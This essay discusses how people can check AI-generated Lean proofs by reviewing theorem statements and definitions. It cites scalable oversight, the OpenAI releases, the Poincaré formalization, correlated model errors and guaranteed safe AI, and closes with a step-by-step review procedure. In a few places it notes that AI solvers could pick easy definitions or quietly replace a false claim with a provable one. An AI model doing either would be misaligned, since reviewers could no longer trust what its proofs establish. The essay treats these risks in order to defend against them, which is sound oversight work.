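*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes the simplest division of work: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." A person has to understand a theorem's statement, definitions and assumptions, but can leave the proof to the verifier. Miranda sees this as a form of scalable oversight, a way for people to supervise AI systems that produce far more than anyone can read.

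The main advantage is that there is much less to read. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the files contain 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statement of one result, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture about algebras built from groups, takes up 223 lines.

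Those short files also contain 218 definitions of their own, spread very unevenly:

| Statement | New definitions |
|---|---|
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | 3 |
| Non-sofic group | 3 |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | 22 |
| Closest vector problem | 40 |
| Spherical codes | 60 |

The 40 definitions for the closest vector problem include OpenAI's own versions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. Reading the Connes statement would take an afternoon, but Kallel and El Louadi think judging it would take days, and only a specialist in von Neumann algebras who also reads Lean fluently could do it.

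OpenAI's records list the ten results as "agent-reviewed". Within a day, a critique claimed that the groups in the Connes counterexample don't meet one of the conjecture's conditions. Other people found an apparent error in the critique, which looked machine-written. Four weeks later the dispute was still unresolved.

Kallel and El Louadi seem wrong to treat this as a case in which reading the statement can't be enough. By their own account, the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way, so the checked proof already shows that the groups meet the condition, unless the kernel has a bug. The dispute is better evidence that qualified readers are scarce than that Miranda's division fails. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) looked at assessments of all ten results and found that no confirmed substantive error remained, though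 it doesn't rule out gaps in the informal proofs.

Miranda accepts that people may read a statement too quickly, and that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. Careful reading can also miss mistakes. AI audits of the Annals statements found some that experienced reviewers had missed. Miranda also suggests that most of what people care about could be formalized, even love. Evidence from rubrics suggests otherwise, because experts change their criteria as they grade.

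### Fixing the definitions before the search

A solver can't pick an easy definition if someone else has already fixed a suitable one. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* divides a famous proof about three-dimensional spaces into 90 milestones, each with a Lean statement and the definitions it needs. AI agents worked on the proofs but could not change the milestones. Mathematicians reviewed the central statements before or during the proof work.

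In each review, reviewers first compared the written statement with its mathematical source and with what later milestones needed. They then read the version that Lean produces after filling in everything the author left implicit, which can reveal unintended assumptions.

In an earlier attempt, people reviewed the Lean code only after the agents had written it, too late to influence the work. With the milestones in place, the main phase took just over two weeks. This doesn't prove that the new order helped, because the team had also spent months preparing sources and a plan of the proof.

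Freezing definitions early can also lock in mistakes. One milestone compared two loops but lacked the assumption that a ring-shaped surface joined them at the start. The team also found an inconsistency in a statement it had already frozen. Agents could report such problems, but mathematicians decided what to change. A coordinator then recorded the new version and reopened every review the change affected.

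*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a library project with a rule for cases where the source itself is false. The AI agents must give a formal counterexample and prove a corrected theorem under a new name, and neither counts as a proof of the original. This stops the agents from quietly replacing a false claim with one they can prove.

Rubrics need a looser version of this rule, such as the one in *APTER*, which allows changes to its general criteria only between training runs.

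### Keeping the author apart from the solver

Someone who writes a theorem statement but gets no credit for a finished proof has no reason to make the theorem easy. But assigning the statement and the proof to separate AI agents may change little. In the Poincaré project, GPT-6 Astra wrote the milestone statements, built most of the proofs and reviewed the statements with Claude Fable 5.1. Most of the real separation came from the mathematicians who also reviewed the statements.

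The project in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* has some agents write statements and others review them. Its researchers suggest adding targeted checks by experts. To make these checks practical, they publish the statements from one case study separately from the proofs, so that readers can compare the statements with the original survey article. This has already exposed differences, such as an algorithm step that the Lean version includes but the survey leaves out, even though one of the survey's bounds depends on that step.

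If the author and solver are separated and never communicate, the author will miss problems that solvers often discover, such as an awkward definition or a theorem that needs a stronger conclusion to be useful later. The solver should therefore be able to send comments, as long as someone else decides whether to act on them.

### Using only reviewed terms

The Poincaré project states its final theorem using only definitions from Mathlib. The proof depends on about 2.8 million lines of code, but a reviewer can judge the statement without reading any of them. Mathlib's definitions have also been tested more through use than new ones have. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, even if this makes the statement files longer.

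Reviewed terms can still form a wrong statement. Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers, powers and an inequality.

The larger problem is that many subjects' terms haven't been formally defined yet. Adding them takes time from reviewers who already have more submissions than they can easily handle. It isn't clear that having AI systems write a library quickly would solve this. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a sphere-packing project whose members tried to clean up AI-generated code but found it easier to throw it away and start again, still with help from AI. The paper concludes that a bad formalization of known results is worse than none.

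### How independent are two definitions?

Another option is to have two authors define the same concept separately and then prove that the definitions agree. The CLEVER audit found most of the faulty specifications this way. The method fails if both authors make the same mistake.

People who work separately often make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Each version was very reliable over a million tests, but two or more versions failed on the same test much more often than independent mistakes would explain.

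Different AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a second model from another company therefore helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

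Reviewers can also lose their independence if they see the proposed definition before forming their own view. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%.

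These experiments show that the risk is real, but not how large it is for formal definitions, which none of them used. An easy precaution is for reviewers to write down what the definition should accept and reject before they see it.

The overlap between two reviewers' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes they both missed. Suppose Ana finds 8 mistakes in a set of definitions and Ben finds 6, with 4 in common. Ana found 4 of Ben's 6, so she seems to catch about two thirds of all mistakes. That suggests a total of 8 ÷ ⅔ = 12. Together they found 10, so about 2 remain.

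This estimate assumes that the reviewers are independent. If Ana had found all 6 of the mistakes Ben found, the same calculation would suggest that none remain, even if both had found only the obvious mistakes and missed all the subtle ones. This error is especially likely when the reviewers are two copies of the same model.

A project could estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by mixing planted errors into their real reviews. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors probably misses at least a fifth of the real ones, because real errors may be harder to spot. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor describe a similar game they used to teach mathematicians to read Lean. A language model wrote a faithful statement and one with a subtle error, and the players had to work out which was which.

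### Committees and AI auditors

An expert committee can ask for more than a faithful translation of the announced statement, as the Yang–Mills committee did when it wrote stronger tests of its own. An automatic comparison with that statement could not have determined what those tests should be.

Few results will get that much attention, and it also matters who picks the experts. DeMillo and Lipton object to hand-picked referees who know where a manuscript came from and what verdict people expect. A committee can hardly avoid knowing where a famous AI proof came from, but it can publish its tests with its verdict so that people who don't trust its members can run the tests themselves.

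AI auditors can read much more than people can, so the usual proposal is that they search for problems and people rule on what they find. This worked well for the Annals statements. In the Connes dispute, however, an unreliable critique took very little effort to produce and a great deal to answer, and some people tried to settle the matter by asking other language models who was right.

An auditor should therefore provide something people can check, such as a counterexample, a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other, or a bad program that meets the specification. A paragraph explaining why a definition "may not capture" a concept is worth investigating, but shouldn't delay a result by itself.

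Human verdicts need checking too. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* concludes that human reviewers are essential but that others must be able to inspect and revise their judgements. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a formalization in kinetic theory in which human review caught a statement that held only trivially.

### Specifications for AI systems that act in the world

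The most ambitious proposal of this kind is "guaranteed safe AI", from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues' *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In it, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

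Suppose the specification for a warehouse robot is that it never exceeds 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person. Even with a valid proof that it meets this specification, the robot could obey the limit and still push a shelf onto someone, because the specification doesn't cover shelves. It could also exceed the limit on a wet floor if the world model used in the proof assumed dry floors and short braking distances.

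Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) concentrates on the second kind of failure. Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that the threats that worry people most involve systems too complex to model well, such as the human body. Hales makes the same distinction in *Mathematical Definitions, Formally Speaking* (2019), saying that a computer can represent mathematics exactly but the external world only approximately.

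Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the guarantee was always relative to a world model, which doesn't need to describe everything and can be deliberately pessimistic. The robot's world model, for example, could assume the worst floor that the warehouse might have.

This is a good answer for narrow tasks with a few measurable hazards, where engineers already work in much the same way. It is much weaker for a general-purpose system, because nobody can list all the harms such a system might cause, and a specification that covers only some of them is a proxy. Skalse's own theorem on reward functions is a reason not to trust a proxy under unlimited optimization. The proposal also gives reviewers more to approve, since they must judge the world model as well as the specification. The proofs about the Wi-Fi handshake,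 for example, failed to prevent an attack because the model left out when a laptop installs its key.

### Is reviewing definitions endless work?

DeMillo and Lipton think all such schemes underestimate the work. Mathematicians needed a century to settle what a polyhedron is, and even with a formal definition, people still have to look for more awkward cases. Definitions also interact, and the number of possible interactions grows very quickly. For any really interesting theorem, they argue, checking the definitions never ends. A company that publishes hundreds of results at once makes unpaid mathematicians do this checking.

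The first part of this argument is too strong. A reviewer of one theorem has to check only the definitions that its statement uses, and only in the combinations that appear there. The 22 definitions in the Connes statement form 231 pairs, but most of these never matter. The completed proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture also contradict DeMillo and Lipton's prediction that formal provers will always report failure on interesting theorems.

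Reading a formal statement is also often easier than they suggest. Buzzard writes in the Xena post that a Lean expert can usually tell easily whether a formal statement matches the informal one. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that after about 10 hours of classes, he could check that AI systems had formalized his own papers correctly. This is one person's account, and authors know their own papers unusually well, but it suggests that many authors could check formal statements of their own results.

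The amount of checking needed depends on the goal. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* distinguishes finding a formal proof of a theorem whose statement is already settled from translating a whole text faithfully. For the proof alone, nobody needs to compare the intermediate definitions with a source, but for a faithful translation the work grows with every definition, theorem and proof in the text.

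DeMillo and Lipton are on firmer ground about the total amount of work. Kallel and El Louadi put the problem as a comparison of two rates. If experts in a field can spend H hours a year on reviews and each review takes a hours, they can review H/a results a year. With 1,000 hours and 40 hours per review, that is 25. If AI systems publish 100 results a year in the field, 75 go unreviewed, however cheap and reliable the proofs are. (The numbers are invented.)

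Both H and a can change. If reviewed libraries cut the time per result to 20 hours and training doubles the hours available, the field can review all 100. Kallel and El Louadi accept that more mathematicians are learning formal languages, and claim only that the shortage will last for years. Still, AI systems can increase their output much faster than people can build libraries or train readers.

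The complaint about who does the work is also justified. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to Buzzard, many of the papers had still not been fully checked five weeks after the release. Avigad and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about formalization, say that the release showed a remarkable disregard for readers and that many of its formal versions differ from the informal ones.

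DeMillo and Lipton suggest that a company choose one theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can defend its definitions. The company would then have to find at least one person who understands the definitions, which is a sensible minimum. The talk wouldn't certify the theorem, since the society accepts all reasonable abstracts.

Publishers can do much more than this. When OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, five mathematicians published a shorter, human-checked version the same day. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) has nearly two million lines of code. Its authors don't suggest that anyone will read it line by line, but they take responsibility for the definitions, the conventions and the claim that the statements express the intended mathematics.

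People also disagree about what a formal proof is worth once the definitions are right. DeMillo and Lipton say that an unreadable proof is useless. Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has checked but calls this an appeal to authority (*Human skepticism and formal verification*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Hales, by contrast, values mathematics above all for its reliability. He led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which he says uncovered and corrected hundreds of errors in the original proof. That is a substantial benefit even if nobody learns anything from reading the formal version. A formal proof doesn't replace understanding, but people can use it to find out whether a theorem is true.

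### From the claim to the signature

These proposals can be combined into a procedure for a single result. It assumes that an AI system drafts the definitions and proves the theorem, and that the organization making the claim pays for the review.

| Step | Who does it | What they record | What sends the definition back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Someone who knows the subject and hasn't seen the formal version | The claim in plain words, its source, and how it treats unusual cases | The source has two reasonable readings |
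| 2. Write the tests | A tester who has seen only the claim | Things to accept, things to reject, and known facts | The tester can't tell what the right answer is |
| 3. Draft the definitions | An AI system or person other than the solver | The statement, every new definition, and the library version | The draft needs an assumption that is not in the claim |
| 4. Try to break them | The tester, with AI auditors | All results, including failed attempts | A wrong answer, a contradiction or an empty definition |
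| 5. Compare and approve | Two reviewers, working separately at first | Findings, hours spent and relevant expertise | Either reviewer finds a difference in meaning |
| 6. Find the proof | The solver, which can't edit the approved file | Failed attempts and reported problems | A counterexample, or a proof that is suspiciously easy |
| 7. Check the result | Someone with a clean copy of the approved file | The kernels used, the axioms and the comparison with the file | The solution proves a different statement |
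| 8. Sign | A named person who took no part in steps 3 and 6 | What the theorem proves and what it leaves out | Any unanswered finding |

The tests are written before the definitions, as in spec-driven development, so that nobody can tailor the tests to a draft. If a test fails, the tester first checks it against the claim, because the test itself may be wrong. After any change to a definition, the tester reruns all the tests, and the reviewers recheck everything that depends on that definition.

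The vacuity check that replaces a theorem's conclusion needs a finished proof, so it belongs in step 7. If the proof still works after the replacement, the statement goes back to step 3, even if both reviewers approved it.

The record should also include the number of problems the system attempted. Kallel and El Louadi ask for this so that others can calculate a success rate, and complain that OpenAI's August release omitted it. Reviewers can also use the number to judge the definitions, because a low success rate makes it more likely that a solved statement was accidentally easy.

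The reviewer should sign a statement specific enough for others to check. "Reviewed by an expert" is too vague. A better statement would be: "I compared version 3 of this statement with Theorem 1.2 of the paper. It covers every case except n = 1. I read all six new definitions and did not read the proof." Kallel and El Louadi suggest that journals require such a review and publish the reviewer's name.

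All this would be excessive for a statement that uses only reviewed terms. Liehr and colleagues give this Lean version of the inequality between two kinds of average:

```
theorem sqrt_mul_le_half_add (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
    √(a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2
```

Nobody has to draft or test a definition to state in Lean that √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 for all real a and b that are at least 0, because Mathlib already defines real numbers, square roots and every other term in the claim. No committee is needed either, since one person can write down the claim and a second can compare it with the Lean version.

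The second person still tries a few cases. With a = b = 0, both sides are 0. With a = b = −1, the left side is 1 and the right side is −1, so the theorem would be false without its two hypotheses. The case a = −1, b = 1 is less helpful, because Lean sets the square root of −1 to 0 and the inequality appears to hold. The reviewer then runs Comparator, checks the list of axioms and signs. The whole review should take a few minutes for a statement like this.
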